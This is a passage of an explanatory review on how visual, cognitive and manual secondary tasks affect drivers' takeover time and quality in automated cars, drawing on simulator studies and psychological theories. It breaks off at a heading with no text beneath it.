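# Visual, cognitive and motor tasks during automated driving and their effects on taking back control

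## Automated driving, takeovers and how they are measured

Automated driving means that a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for a sustained stretch of road. The systems in private cars can do this only under certain conditions, so a person sits behind the wheel and drives when the automation reaches its limits. Researchers call this return to manual driving a takeover. A secondary task is anything the driver does during automated driving other than driving or watching the road, such as reading, talking, typing a message or holding a cup of coffee. The concern is that such tasks make the takeover slower or worse. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found 129 studies that had timed takeovers, 116 of them published in 2015 or later.

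### Level 2, Level 3 and the silent failure

Carmakers and researchers grade automation on the engineering body SAE's scale from 0 to 5. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls Level 2 "partial" and Level 3 "conditional" driving automation. German authors often write "highly automated" for Level 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and the system and step in without being prompted. Wandtner (2018), in *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, gives Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. At Level 3, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, the driver does not have to monitor anything but must stay available to drive. Level 3 systems are therefore broadly meant to allow activities such as watching a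 film, where the law permits it, whereas a driver who did so at Level 2 would be neglecting the duty to monitor.

The level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. The driver's behaviour does not change the level, so someone who ignores the road at Level 2 is still responsible for supervising.

A Level 3 car that reaches a limit issues a takeover request, usually a tone and a dashboard symbol. SAE's *Automated driving*, an early summary sheet, defines this as a notification that the driver should "promptly begin or resume" driving. At Level 2 there may be no such signal. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) gives the example of a driver in a construction zone who sees the car following invalid lane markings and overrides the steering. In a silent failure like this, the automation gives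 no warning, so only a driver who is looking can catch it. Part of this duty remains at Level 3. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of SAE's table of roles, lists among the Level 3 user's tasks being receptive to failures in the vehicle's own systems as well as to requests.

After a request, the driver knows that something is wrong and has to find out what, but in a silent failure the driver must first notice the problem, and a task that occupies the eyes can prevent that altogether. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, concludes that secondary tasks affect the safety of a takeover especially when the driver has to recognise the need for it without a request. In experiments that compared the two situations directly, Zhang and colleagues found that a request shortened the takeover by 0.58 seconds on average. This figure may understate the delay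 in silent failures, because drivers who never react have no takeover time to include in the average.

### One takeover on a timeline

In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in a BMW simulator for *Take over!*. In the simulated scene, the driver was busy with a tablet while the car travelled at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The car ahead then swerved left and revealed a crash, and at the same instant a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Researchers still use the points that the team marked on the timeline of this event.

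Timing starts at the takeover request or, in a silent failure, at the event that calls for action. The time budget is the time from that point until the car would collide if it carried on unchanged. In one study, half the drivers had five seconds and half had seven, which at 120 km/h is 167 and 233 metres of road. Where there is no obstacle, the budget ends when the car reaches the system's limit, such as the point where the lane markings end.

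After a takeover request, a driver looks back at the road, touches the steering wheel and then takes a first deliberate action. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) cites earlier experiments in which the first look came after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds and the first touch after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. The time from the request to that touch is the hands-on time, and the time from the request to the first deliberate action is the takeover time. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down; they attributed smaller inputs to steadying the car. When there is nothing to avoid, the action may be pressing the button that switches the automation off.

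Drivers do not always take back control in the sequence a timeline shows. In Wandtner's simulator experiment, 9 of 30 drivers who had been typing on a handheld tablet braked before either hand was back on the wheel.

After the first action, the driver still needs time to settle into driving. Wandtner calls this the control stabilisation time, and it can last longer than the emergency itself. TRL's *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021) describes a period of recalibration in which drivers may drift across lane lines during the first few seconds. Understanding the traffic can take even longer. UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving*, a simulator study of 60 people aged 20 to 76, found that 90 per cent of heavily distracted drivers had looked at the road after three to four seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after six to seven, had switched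 off the automation after seven to eight, and had first glanced at the mirror and speedometer after twelve to fifteen. These times describe slow drivers, so they are not comparable with averages from other studies, but a safe time budget has to be based on slow drivers.

Published studies measure takeover time in different ways. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) attribute this to the common definition, which is the time from the takeover request to "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take that start to be the moment the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel, and others take it to be the first conscious steering or braking. If a driver grips the wheel 1.5 seconds after the request and brakes at 2.5 seconds, the takeover time could be reported as either 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. Liang and colleagues use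 the first conscious action, with the same two-degree and ten-per-cent thresholds.

### What half a second costs

Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres each second, so it travels about 85 metres before the average driver takes over, and a further half-second delay adds about 16 metres.

Whether 16 metres matters depends on what lies ahead. Wandtner's drivers were doing 120 km/h, six seconds from a lane blocked by broken-down cars, with traffic filling the lane beside them. To stop in time they had to begin an emergency stop within four seconds. The last two seconds of the budget, about 67 metres, were braking distance, which works out at a steady deceleration of 8.3 m/s². Now let a driver start the same stop half a second too late. Only 50 metres remain, and the speed *v* on reaching the cars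 follows from

*v*² = 33.3² − 2 × 8.3 × 50,

which gives about 17 m/s, or 60 km/h. With a few seconds in hand, the same half-second would hardly matter.

Drivers also take over more slowly when the time budget is longer. When Zhang and colleagues compared long and short budgets within the same experiments, the long ones added 1.35 seconds on average. TRL notes that people sometimes use the time to finish what they were doing. As a result, the pooled averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the highest from an experiment that used a 60-second countdown as the request. A takeover time depends on both how quickly the driver can respond and how quickly the driver felt obliged to, so it means little unless the time budget is reported with it.

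### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Gold's two groups show that a faster takeover is not necessarily a better one. Liang and colleagues list their average takeover times as 2.10 seconds with a five-second time budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second one. The five-second group took over faster but had only 2.9 seconds left to complete the manoeuvre, compared with 4.1 for the other group. They also used the brake more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of the fifteen drivers in the five-second group made needless full stops or swerves onto the hard shoulder.

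Researchers measure takeover quality in many ways. Gold and colleagues used the highest acceleration after the request, combining braking and steering as √(*a*² along the road + *a*² across it) because both use the same tyre grip. A high value means a harsh manoeuvre near the limit of control. Drivers coming out of automation reached 6.8 m/s² with the five-second budget and 5.7 m/s² with the seven-second one, while people who had been driving manually throughout reached 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² in the same situations. The difference between automated and manual driving was statistically significant even in these small groups, but the difference between five and seven seconds was not, so on this measure the case against the shorter budget is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

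Another common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest value reached by the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed of approach. A car 30 metres from a stationary obstacle and approaching at 15 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. Lane keeping is a suitable measure for takeovers in which no collision is imminent. In 2016 Zeeb and colleagues had 79 drivers resume control in such situations after writing an email, reading the news, watching a video or doing nothing. The tasks made no difference to how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel, but those who had been reading or watching strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane, an effect that would not have shown up in hands-on time alone.

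Crashes are the most straightforward measure, but even they need to be separated by cause. Wandtner counted 20 crashes in 150 takeovers. In 6 of them the driver hit the broken-down cars, and in the other 14 the driver changed lanes into passing traffic, a bad decision that a shorter reaction time would not have prevented.

The measures can also conflict. A driver who brakes violently scores well on safety margin, because the time to collision stays long, but scores badly on harshness and may be hit from behind. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and found no accepted standard among them. "Worse quality" may therefore mean something very different from one paper to the next.

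### The standard tasks

Experimenters try to load the eyes, mind and hands separately to find out which part of a secondary task impairs takeovers. They never fully succeed because, as Wandtner notes, nearly every task requires some thought.

Cognitive tasks occupy thought and memory but leave the eyes and hands free. The usual choice is the n-back, in which the driver hears a series of items and, after each one, reports the item that came *n* steps earlier. In a 2-back with the digits 4, 7, 1, 9, the right answer is 4 after hearing 1 and 7 after hearing 9. The driver has to update a short list in memory continuously.

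The Surrogate Reference Task (SuRT) mainly loads the eyes. The driver searches a screen of circles for the odd one out and selects it by hand, so SuRT is strictly a visual-manual task. Watching a video on a fixed screen is closer to a purely visual task. Gold and colleagues presented SuRT in 30-second bursts with a minute between them, and added a score graph to keep people absorbed.

Typing is the visual-manual task closest to everyday life. Wandtner compared it with related tasks by having drivers reproduce sentences of five or six words in four ways: hearing them and repeating them aloud, reading them aloud from a tablet, typing them on a tablet fixed to the centre console, and typing them on the same tablet held in the hands. The material is nearly the same in each version, so a difference between the two typing versions should come from holding the tablet, though a held tablet may also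 be in a different position from a mounted one.

Experimenters have occupied drivers' hands but not their eyes by giving them a toddler's shape-sorter toy inside a bag. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, a review of such experiments by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes how drivers had to pull their hands out of the bag before they could steer.

### Operating, holding and turning away

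Papers often use "motor" or "manual" load to describe typing, holding a magazine and rummaging behind the seat. Jarosch and colleagues separate these activities because the driver has to do something different in each case before taking the wheel. A driver tapping a mounted screen is operating a device, and can lift the hand away at once. A driver holding a magazine may hardly be moving, but has to put it down, drop it or drive with one hand. A driver who has turned round must first turn back. In a second version of the bag task, used in a road test, the bag was on the back seat, so drivers had to twist round to search it.

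| Task | Eyes on the task | Hands operate something | Hands occupied | Body turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken 2-back | no | no | no | no |
| Video on a fixed screen | yes | no | no | no |
| SuRT or typing, mounted tablet | yes | yes | no | no |
| SuRT or typing, handheld tablet | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reading a printed magazine | yes | only to turn pages | yes | no |
| Shape-sorter toy in a bag | no | yes | yes | no |
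| Searching a bag on the back seat | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The labels affect how pooled results should be interpreted. Zhang and colleagues code a task as "motoric" if the hand has to perform some operation, such as tapping, and record separately whether the driver holds a device. They code reading a magazine held in the hand as handheld but not motoric, and tapping a mounted screen as motoric but not handheld. Their findings about "motoric tasks" are therefore about operating things and don't cover the effect of simply holding a phone.

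Hands-off driving means automated driving with no hand on the wheel, whether the driver's hands are empty or holding something. In Wandtner's experiment, all participants had instructions to take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals whenever the automation was on, even when they had no task. Comparing the handheld tablet condition with the no-task condition therefore shows the effect of holding a tablet rather than having empty hands, but not whether a hand resting on the wheel would have helped. Zhang and colleagues' pooled figures cannot show this either, because they left out studies that required a hand on the wheel.

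Measuring the effect of hand position requires an experiment that varies it while keeping the task the same. Gold, Damböck and colleagues ran one with 32 drivers in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, comparing monitoring the system with hands on the wheel to monitoring it by eye only.

Hands-on time is also a weaker measure when drivers are holding something, because it ends when the first hand reaches the wheel, even if the other is still occupied. At the takeover request, 5 of Wandtner's 30 drivers laid the handheld tablet on the passenger seat and 12 dropped it onto their thighs. The remaining 13 kept hold of it and took over with the other hand.

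## What theory predicts for each kind of task

When a driver steers with one hand while still holding a tablet in the other, whether the tablet delays the takeover depends on how much the two tasks interfere with each other. Psychologists debated this kind of interference long before automated driving. A literature review by VDA, the German car industry's association, found that researchers tended to explain drivers' behaviour in takeovers only after observing it. Such explanations are of little use to an engineer who has to decide in advance what a driver should be allowed to do. Several theories, however, make predictions specific enough to be tested and proved wrong.

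### Hands and mind in parallel

In 2015, Zeeb and colleagues proposed that a takeover request starts a physical and a mental process at the same time. The driver returns their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, reaching a state the researchers call motor readiness. Meanwhile, the driver looks up, takes in the scene, updates a mental picture of the traffic and chooses what to do. The driver can act once both processes have finished. The idea comes from threaded cognition, Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen's theory that people can pursue several goals at once as long as the goals do not compete for the same perceptual, mental or motor resource.

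A task that occupies the eyes or mind should therefore slow the mental branch but not the hands, and holding something should do the opposite. Zeeb and colleagues tested the first prediction with 89 drivers in a Daimler simulator, who typed or searched the internet on the car's built-in display. A broken-down vehicle then blocked their lane while traffic filled the lane beside it. The team grouped the drivers by how often they had looked up in the minute before. Those who looked up least had gone an average of 44 seconds without glancing at the road. They touched the wheel as soon as everyone else, but they braked after 2.31 seconds, compared with 1.63 for those who looked up most, and 45 per cent of them crashed, compared with 15 per cent.

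The team concluded from this that mental processes, not motor ones, determine takeover time. But the experiment could hardly have shown a motor delay, because drivers worked the display with a rotary knob they could let go of at once, and the only useful response was to brake, which needs no hands. The drivers also chose how often to look up, so the slow group may have been slow for other reasons.

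A formula makes the logic of the model plain:

takeover time = max(*eyes* + *decision*, *release* + *reach*) + *action*

Here "max" means the longer of the two sums. The following figures are invented for illustration. The driver needs 0.6 seconds to look up and 1.2 seconds to decide, so the mental branch takes 1.8 seconds. Putting down a tablet takes 0.8 seconds and reaching for the wheel takes 0.7, so the hands branch takes 1.5 seconds. Because the mental branch is longer, putting down the tablet doesn't delay the takeover. If putting it down takes 1.5 seconds instead, the hands branch grows to 2.2 seconds and the takeover comes 0.4 seconds later. The delay is less than the extra 0.7 seconds because the hands branch was originally 0.3 seconds shorter than the mental branch.

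Real drivers vary, so the slack absorbs less delay than the averages suggest. Suppose the hands branch takes 1.0 second in half of all takeovers and 2.0 seconds in the other half. Its average is 1.5 seconds, which is below 1.8. But the slow half of takeovers take 2.0 seconds, which raises the overall average from 1.8 to 1.9. A tablet can therefore delay takeovers even when the hands are ready first on average.

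### How long an arm takes

The reach itself obeys one of the more dependable regularities in psychology. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Fitts found that the time for an aimed movement grows with the distance *D* to the target and shrinks with the target's width *W*:

movement time = *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the person and the kind of movement; in Fitts's tapping experiments, *b* was roughly a tenth of a second. Because the relationship is logarithmic, doubling the distance adds only *b* to the movement time. A hand 40 centimetres from a 10-centimetre stretch of steering wheel should arrive about a tenth of a second later than one 20 centimetres away. The position of a mounted screen should therefore have little effect on the time needed to reach the wheel, though it may affect the eyes.

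Putting down an object is also an aimed movement. Dropping a tablet into one's lap needs almost no aim. Laying it on a passenger seat 50 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres away gives a logarithm of about 1.3. Putting a coffee cup into a holder 30 centimetres away, with a centimetre to spare, gives 5.9, because for a close fit *W* is the clearance. At a tenth of a second per unit, the cup should take nearly half a second longer than the tablet. Fitts's law thus suggests that releasing the object is the slow part, and that small, spillable things take longer to put down than large, flat ones. The law covers only the movement, not any hesitation over where to put the object.

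### Why braking escapes

For a driver who only has to brake, the time the foot takes to reach the brake replaces the hands branch in the formula. Zeeb and colleagues give about 1.5 seconds as a typical time for this movement. In the invented example, the mental branch still takes 1.8 seconds, so braking starts at the same moment whether the driver takes 0.8 or 1.5 seconds to put down the tablet. Holding an object should therefore delay steering but not braking.

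Jarosch and colleagues report this kind of contrast from the experiment with the shape-sorter toy in a bag. When the drivers had to change lanes, those with their hands in the bag took over about 0.7 seconds later than those with a purely mental task or no task. When the drivers had to stop behind a broken-down vehicle, the delay disappeared. Drivers can avoid the delay this way only where braking solves the problem, and they still need a hand on the wheel if, for example, the car is drifting out of its lane on a bend.

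### Are the branches independent?

The formula holds only if neither branch delays the other. *Why is steering not the same as braking?* (Zeeb and colleagues, 2017) provides data to test this. The study's 95 drivers read or proofread a text on a tablet, mounted for some and handheld for others, or had no task. In one takeover they had to steer against a gust of wind, and in another they had to brake behind a car that cut in.

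The steering and braking times appear to fit the model, but the times of the first look at the road do not. Holding the tablet delayed the first steering from 2.25 to 2.80 seconds and the first braking only from 2.91 to 3.13 seconds, a difference small enough to be chance. But it also delayed the first look at the road, from 0.95 to 1.32 seconds in the steering takeover and from 0.88 to 1.14 seconds in the braking takeover. If the branches were independent, holding something would not delay when drivers look up.

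The explanation lies in how people got rid of the tablet:

| What drivers with a handheld tablet did (steering takeover) | Drivers | First look at road | First steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it aside, then took over | 12 | 2.04 s | 3.43 s |
| Put it aside while taking over | 23 | 0.92 s | 2.54 s |
| Took over, then put it aside | 4 | 1.22 s | 2.38 s |

Drivers who did both at once looked up as quickly as drivers with a mounted tablet. In the braking takeover they also braked as quickly, at 2.91 seconds, so for them the branches were about as independent as the model requires. Nearly a third of the group cleared the tablet away first and braked at 3.55 seconds, so they did not avoid the delay as braking is supposed to allow.

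Drivers who put the tablet away before looking at the road may have needed their eyes to find a place for it, as Fitts's law would suggest for any careful placement. Or they may have felt no urgency and tidied up first, since nobody told them which method to use. In either case, the times add up instead of overlapping. With the invented figures, such a driver spends 0.8 seconds on the tablet before starting the 1.8 seconds of looking and deciding, so the tablet delays the takeover by the full 0.8 seconds. An average delay for handheld devices therefore combines small delays for many drivers with large delays for a minority.

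Interference could also run the other way, with a mental task slowing the hands. Zeeb and colleagues expected drivers to return their hands to the wheel almost by reflex, however absorbing the text was. They were surprised that in the steering takeover, readers touched the wheel half a second later than drivers with no task. But about half of those readers were holding the tablet, so the delay may reflect holding as well as reading. Among drivers with a mounted tablet, the delay was 0.31 seconds, which could be due to chance. In their 2016 experiment, the task made no difference to hands-on time. That seems to support the reflex better, but with 79 drivers the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

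### Availability depends on what the road demands

*Understanding and applying the concept of Driver availability in automated driving* (Marberger, Mielenz and colleagues, 2018) starts instead with the time available. It defines a driver's availability as the time budget minus the time that driver needs for a safe takeover. A driver who needs five seconds has two to spare on a seven-second budget, but the same driver in the same state is one second short on a four-second budget.

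According to Jarosch and colleagues, the time a driver needs to take back control depends on three transitions. The sensory transition is from what the driver can currently see and hear to what the situation requires. The motor transition involves changing posture and freeing occupied hands. The cognitive transition is from the mental rules of the secondary task to those of driving. Tiredness and unwillingness to stop the secondary task can lengthen all three.

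The sensory transition involves hearing as much as sight. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers could miss a purely visual request, especially while doing another visual task. The 95th percentile of reaction times, which only the slowest 5% exceed, rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. Headphones might have the same effect on a purely auditory request, though Jarosch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

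The model predicts that a task's harm varies with the gap between the driver's present state and the state the situation requires. Holding an object, for example, seriously hinders a swerve but hardly hinders a stop. Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024), in *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*, describe a closely related idea, in which readiness builds up after the request and has to reach a threshold before the time budget runs out. Harder situations have higher thresholds. They also identify the weakness of the whole approach, which is that researchers have not agreed on how to measure readiness or where the thresholds lie. Until they do, researchers have to measure the time a driver needs in an experiment before they can subtract it from the budget, so the model is better for organising results than for predicting them.

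Because it allows for tiredness, it also raises the possibility, which the other theories leave out, that a secondary task might help. Mark Young and Neville Stanton argued in 2002 that people's mental capacity shrinks when they have too little to do. On that view, a driver writing an email could be better prepared than one staring at an empty motorway. Zeeb and colleagues considered this explanation for their 2016 results, in which emailing did less harm than watching a video, but they pointed out that drivers with no secondary task had performed best. Their simulated trip lasted half an hour, which may be too short for boredom to set in.

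### Two tasks at once, or one after the other

Many predictions about secondary tasks come from multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the mind has several pools of capacity. Seeing draws on a different pool from hearing, processing words on a different pool from processing positions in space, and perceiving or thinking on a different pool from responding. Two tasks interfere to the extent that they draw on the same pools, which would explain why people can follow a story on the radio while steering but cannot read one.

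Driving requires vision, spatial reasoning and the hands. A spoken 2-back memory task shares little with driving except mental effort, so it should interfere least with taking back control. Watching a film occupies the eyes, and typing occupies the eyes and hands. Tetris should interfere most because it occupies the eyes and hands and also requires spatial reasoning.

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Using Task Switching to Explain Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities*, object that this theory is about doing two things at once, which a Level 3 driver does not do. A driver who is typing when the request comes stops typing and then drives. Psychologists call this task switching, and its best-known result is the switch cost, which means that people respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after changing tasks than when they repeat the same one.

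A takeover always involves switching tasks, because the car was driving until the request. The closest a driver can come to repeating a task is to switch from one that resembles driving, and Shi and Bengler expect the switch to be easier the closer the resemblance. They judge resemblance by whether the two tasks use the same parts of working memory, the system that holds words, images and locations in mind for a few seconds, and whether both require choosing and making responses. Watching a documentary requires no response, while typing a summary requires responses at the typist's own pace and has no spatial element. Tetris, like driving, needs vision, a sense of space and well-timed movements. It should therefore produce the fastest takeovers, whereas multiple resource theory predicts the slowest. Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, reports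 that data from real drives favoured the prediction based on similarity.

Switching from one sense to another may also slow a driver's response. In 2001 the psychologists Charles Spence, Michael Nicholls and Jon Driver found that people reacted faster to a signal if the previous one had come through the same sense, which is known as the modality shifting effect. A driver who has been looking at a screen would then have a small advantage over one who has been listening to an audiobook. But Shi also argues that the listener may have been watching the road and may have worked out what to do before the request sounds. These two effects favor different drivers, so we can't use task switching to make a firm prediction about spoken tasks without also knowing where the driver was looking.

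Shi's point about the listener affects how to interpret much of the evidence against visual tasks. Experimenters usually compare a task that needs the eyes with one that leaves them free. If the visual group takes over later, looking at a screen may have slowed them, or watching the road may have helped the others. Shi suggests separating these effects by blocking everyone's view of the road until the takeover request. If the visual group were still slower, the cause would be looking at the screen.

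Task switching also conflicts with the two-branch model over timing. Shi adopts a scheme by Joshua Rubinstein, David Meyer and Jeffrey Evans in which a person shifts to the new goal, identifies what is happening, activates the new rules, selects a response and then moves, with each stage starting only when the previous one has ended. If the illustrative driver follows this sequence literally and leaves every hand movement to the end, the action comes after 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.3 seconds, compared with 1.8 in the parallel model, and the tablet always adds its full 0.8 seconds. That reading is too strict. In the 2017 experiment, drivers with a mounted tablet had a hand on the wheel 0.77 seconds before they steered, so they evidently did not finish deciding before they moved their hands. The scheme is more plausible for choosing a manoeuvre than for returning the hands to the wheel, which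 is the same movement whatever the driver decides.

Preparation should reduce the loss of performance when drivers switch tasks. Drivers at Level 3 know that their next task will be driving, and the United Nations rules for such systems, as Shi and Bengler describe them, require at least ten seconds' notice, which is ample time to change goals. The losses measured in laboratory studies, with intervals of a fraction of a second, may therefore be less relevant to a routine takeover than to an emergency.

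### Practised reactions and fresh decisions

The cognitive control hypothesis could explain why a demanding conversation might impair some takeovers but not others, which neither sharing nor switching explains. Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) proposed it for ordinary driving in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*. It predicts that mental load harms only the parts of driving that need cognitive control, the deliberate attention people give to unfamiliar tasks and to tasks where the right response varies. It also predicts that well-practised reactions with a single fixed response are unharmed and sometimes even improve.

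Braking for a car that suddenly looms larger in the windscreen is a largely automatic reaction. Engstrom, Markkula and colleagues knew of no experiment with realistic events in which mental load had slowed it. Changing lanes is different, because the right choice depends on the surrounding traffic. An n-back memory task should therefore leave emergency braking during a takeover unaffected but make drivers worse at choosing a gap. A takeover experiment by Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (2026), has since supported the prediction about braking.

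The prediction about steering is harder to test. In the 2017 tablet experiment, drivers with a text to read steered later than drivers without one but did not brake reliably later, which fits the prediction. But some of the drivers with a text were holding the tablet, and the steering and braking takeovers differed in what drivers had to notice as well as what they had to do. The cleaner comparison, between reading and proofreading, showed no reliable difference in either takeover.

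The hypothesis also risks becoming circular if researchers call a reaction automatic because load failed to slow it. It is most useful when they classify the reactions beforehand. Silent failures are a good case because most drivers have braked for a slowing car thousands of times, but few have had much practice at noticing that an automated car is following the wrong line. If the hypothesis is right, a phone call should impair a driver's reaction more in a silent failure of this kind than behind a braking lorry, even when the driver is watching the road.

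### Where the predictions part

The theories agree that handheld typing is a bad idea, so experiments that show it to be harmful do little to choose between them. Other tasks divide them more sharply:

| Task | Parallel branches | Multiple resources | Task switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken 2-back | slower decision, hands unaffected | least harm | depends on whether the driver watched the road |
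| Film on a fixed screen | slower decision, hands unaffected | harm through the eyes | slower than Tetris |
| Tetris on a fixed screen | slower decision, hands quickly free | most harm | fastest of the visual tasks |
| Typing, handheld rather than mounted | steering later if the hands finish last, braking unaffected | no clear difference if both need the same eyes and fingers | an extra movement before steering |

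Some of the conflict between resource theory and task switching comes from assuming that drivers stop the other task as soon as they are asked to take over. In the 2017 experiment, most of the drivers who were holding a tablet put it aside while they took over, so they were doing two things at once for a second or two, even at Level 3. Resource theory may describe that overlap well, and task switching may describe the moments before it. At Level 2 the overlap lasts for the whole drive, and a driver who types needs their eyes for both the typing and the road.

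## Simulator experiments comparing visual, cognitive and motor tasks

A fair comparison of secondary tasks changes only the task that drivers do before the same takeover. Driving simulators make this feasible because they can present every driver with the same near-crash. Designing tasks that differ in only one respect is harder. Wandtner's experiment with spoken and typed sentences comes closest to this. It was also published in 2018 as a journal article, *Effects of Non-Driving Related Task Modalities on Takeover Performance*, by Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt.

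### One sentence, four versions

Each of the 30 drivers faced the same emergency five times, once with no task and once with each version of the sentence task: repeating aloud, reading aloud, typing on a mounted tablet and typing on a handheld one. Wandtner varied the order so that each condition came first for six drivers. Traffic filled the next lane, so the drivers had to brake.

Drivers took an average of 1.78 seconds to touch the steering wheel when they held the tablet and 1.33 seconds when it was mounted on the centre console, according to a review by Jarosch and colleagues, including Wandtner. Both versions of the task used the same sentences and on-screen keyboard, and drivers rated their workload as almost equal, at 7.1 and 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 15. The extra 0.45 seconds came from holding the tablet or from its different position. Typing itself seems to have delayed the hands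 little, since drivers who typed on the mounted tablet were not reliably slower to touch the wheel than drivers who read aloud with empty hands.

Drivers returned their hands to the wheel later when reading aloud than when they had no task. Under a strict version of the parallel-branches model, there should have been no delay, because the drivers weren't holding anything. Either returning the hands to the wheel is less reflexive than the model assumes, or drivers look up before they reach for it.

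The delay in returning hands to the wheel did not reliably carry over to braking. Braking times differed overall across the five conditions (p = 0.02), and drivers braked most slowly on average when the task needed their eyes. But no pair of conditions differed reliably after Wandtner corrected for the number of comparisons. The closest was handheld typing versus no task (p = 0.10). The delay probably did not carry over reliably because drivers can brake while their hands are still busy. Nine drivers with the handheld tablet braked before touching the wheel, compared with five with the mounted tablet and three with no task.

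That result does not rule out a real delay. Five conditions make ten pairs, and the usual correction then requires p < 0.005 for each. If the difference between one driver's braking times in two conditions has a standard deviation of, for example, 0.6 seconds, the standard error of the average difference across 30 drivers is 0.6/√30 = 0.11 seconds. The average difference would then have to exceed about three times that, or 0.33 seconds, to count as reliable. The experiment would usually fail to detect a true delay of 0.2 seconds, which is nearly 7 metres of road at 120 km/h.

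In Wandtner's experiment, the minimum time to collision was reliably shorter after typing on the handheld tablet than after the spoken task, but not reliably shorter than after typing on the mounted tablet. This supports a narrower claim than the summary by Jarosch and colleagues, which says that the handheld tablet worsened takeover quality. Peak braking was about the same in every condition (p = 0.97), so drivers who started late did not compensate by braking harder and stopped closer to the obstacle.

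Drivers crashed seven times with the handheld tablet, four times each with the mounted tablet, reading aloud and no task, and once with the spoken task, but these counts are weaker evidence for ranking the tasks than they seem. Eleven of the 20 crashes happened at a driver's first encounter with the emergency. Only 11 drivers crashed at all, so all of them crashed at their first encounter, and the 19 who avoided a crash then never had one later. The crash rate fell from 11 in 30 first encounters to 9 in 120 later ones, a far larger difference than any between the tasks. With so few people crashing, the counts depend heavily on which task each of them happened to get first.

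### Steering takeovers and braking takeovers

Typing on a handheld tablet occupies the eyes as well as the hands. The shape-sorter experiment that Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich published in 2015 separates the two better, because drivers could feel for the shapes inside a bag without looking down. The 24 participants had practised the takeover well and had about eight seconds to change lanes.

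Three experiments with different objects and scenarios produced fairly similar results. Occupied hands delayed steering by 0.7 seconds in the bag experiment and by 0.55 seconds in the 2017 tablet experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, and delayed the first touch of the wheel by 0.45 seconds in Wandtner's. Neither the bag experiment nor Wandtner's detected a delay in braking, and the 0.22-second delay in the tablet experiment could have been chance. This agreement is the best simulator evidence that full hands hinder drivers mainly when they have to steer.

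None of these experiments compared steering and braking in otherwise identical situations. The scenes may have differed in urgency, for example, and Jarosch and colleagues note that holding something seems to delay drivers more when a takeover is less urgent. A better test would stage an obstacle that could be avoided either way and tell half the drivers to brake and half to steer.

Drivers who brake on time may still steer less well if their hands were occupied, and brake times don't measure this. In Wandtner's experiment, the emergency took place on a bend, so drivers had to steer as well as brake, and 13 of the 30 still had the tablet in one hand. In the 2017 experiment, Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers who had been holding the tablet kept their lane less well after taking over.

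### When nothing is urgent

The longest delays come from non-urgent takeovers. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton compared drivers reading a printed magazine with drivers who had no task, in takeovers without an emergency. Jarosch and colleagues report that the median time to resume control was 4.6 seconds without a task and 6.1 seconds with the magazine. This 1.5-second increase is at least twice the delay that occupied hands caused in the more urgent takeovers. But reading the magazine also occupied the drivers' eyes and minds, and no drivers read the same text from a stand, so the increase can't be attributed to holding the magazine.

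In 2013, Petermann-Stock and colleagues used a quiz game in a similarly relaxed takeover. Drivers who read the questions took longer to take over than drivers who heard them, but the difference was not reliable. When drivers had to use both their eyes and hands to play, they took 1.3 seconds longer than with the spoken version. The slowest drivers took between 5.7 and 8.8 seconds.

The quiz ran on a device installed in the car, so long delays can occur even when drivers are not holding anything. Other experiments with installed devices found almost no delay. Diederichs had drivers read from the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel and scroll with buttons on the wheel. They took over only 0.1 seconds later than drivers who were supervising the automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This setup keeps drivers' eyes near the windscreen and their fingers near the rim,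 so it may be close to the best case for a visual-manual task. In the 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers who wrote emails on a touchscreen in the centre console matched those with no task in both speed and lane keeping.

Delays in relaxed takeovers may also reflect how willing drivers are to stop what they are doing. Someone who reads to the end of a paragraph before looking up adds a second or two to the takeover time but may be in no danger. The 1.5 seconds in the magazine experiment should therefore not be added to the time a driver needs in an emergency. It is more useful for deciding how early a car should announce a planned takeover, such as one before a motorway exit.

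### Eyes against memory

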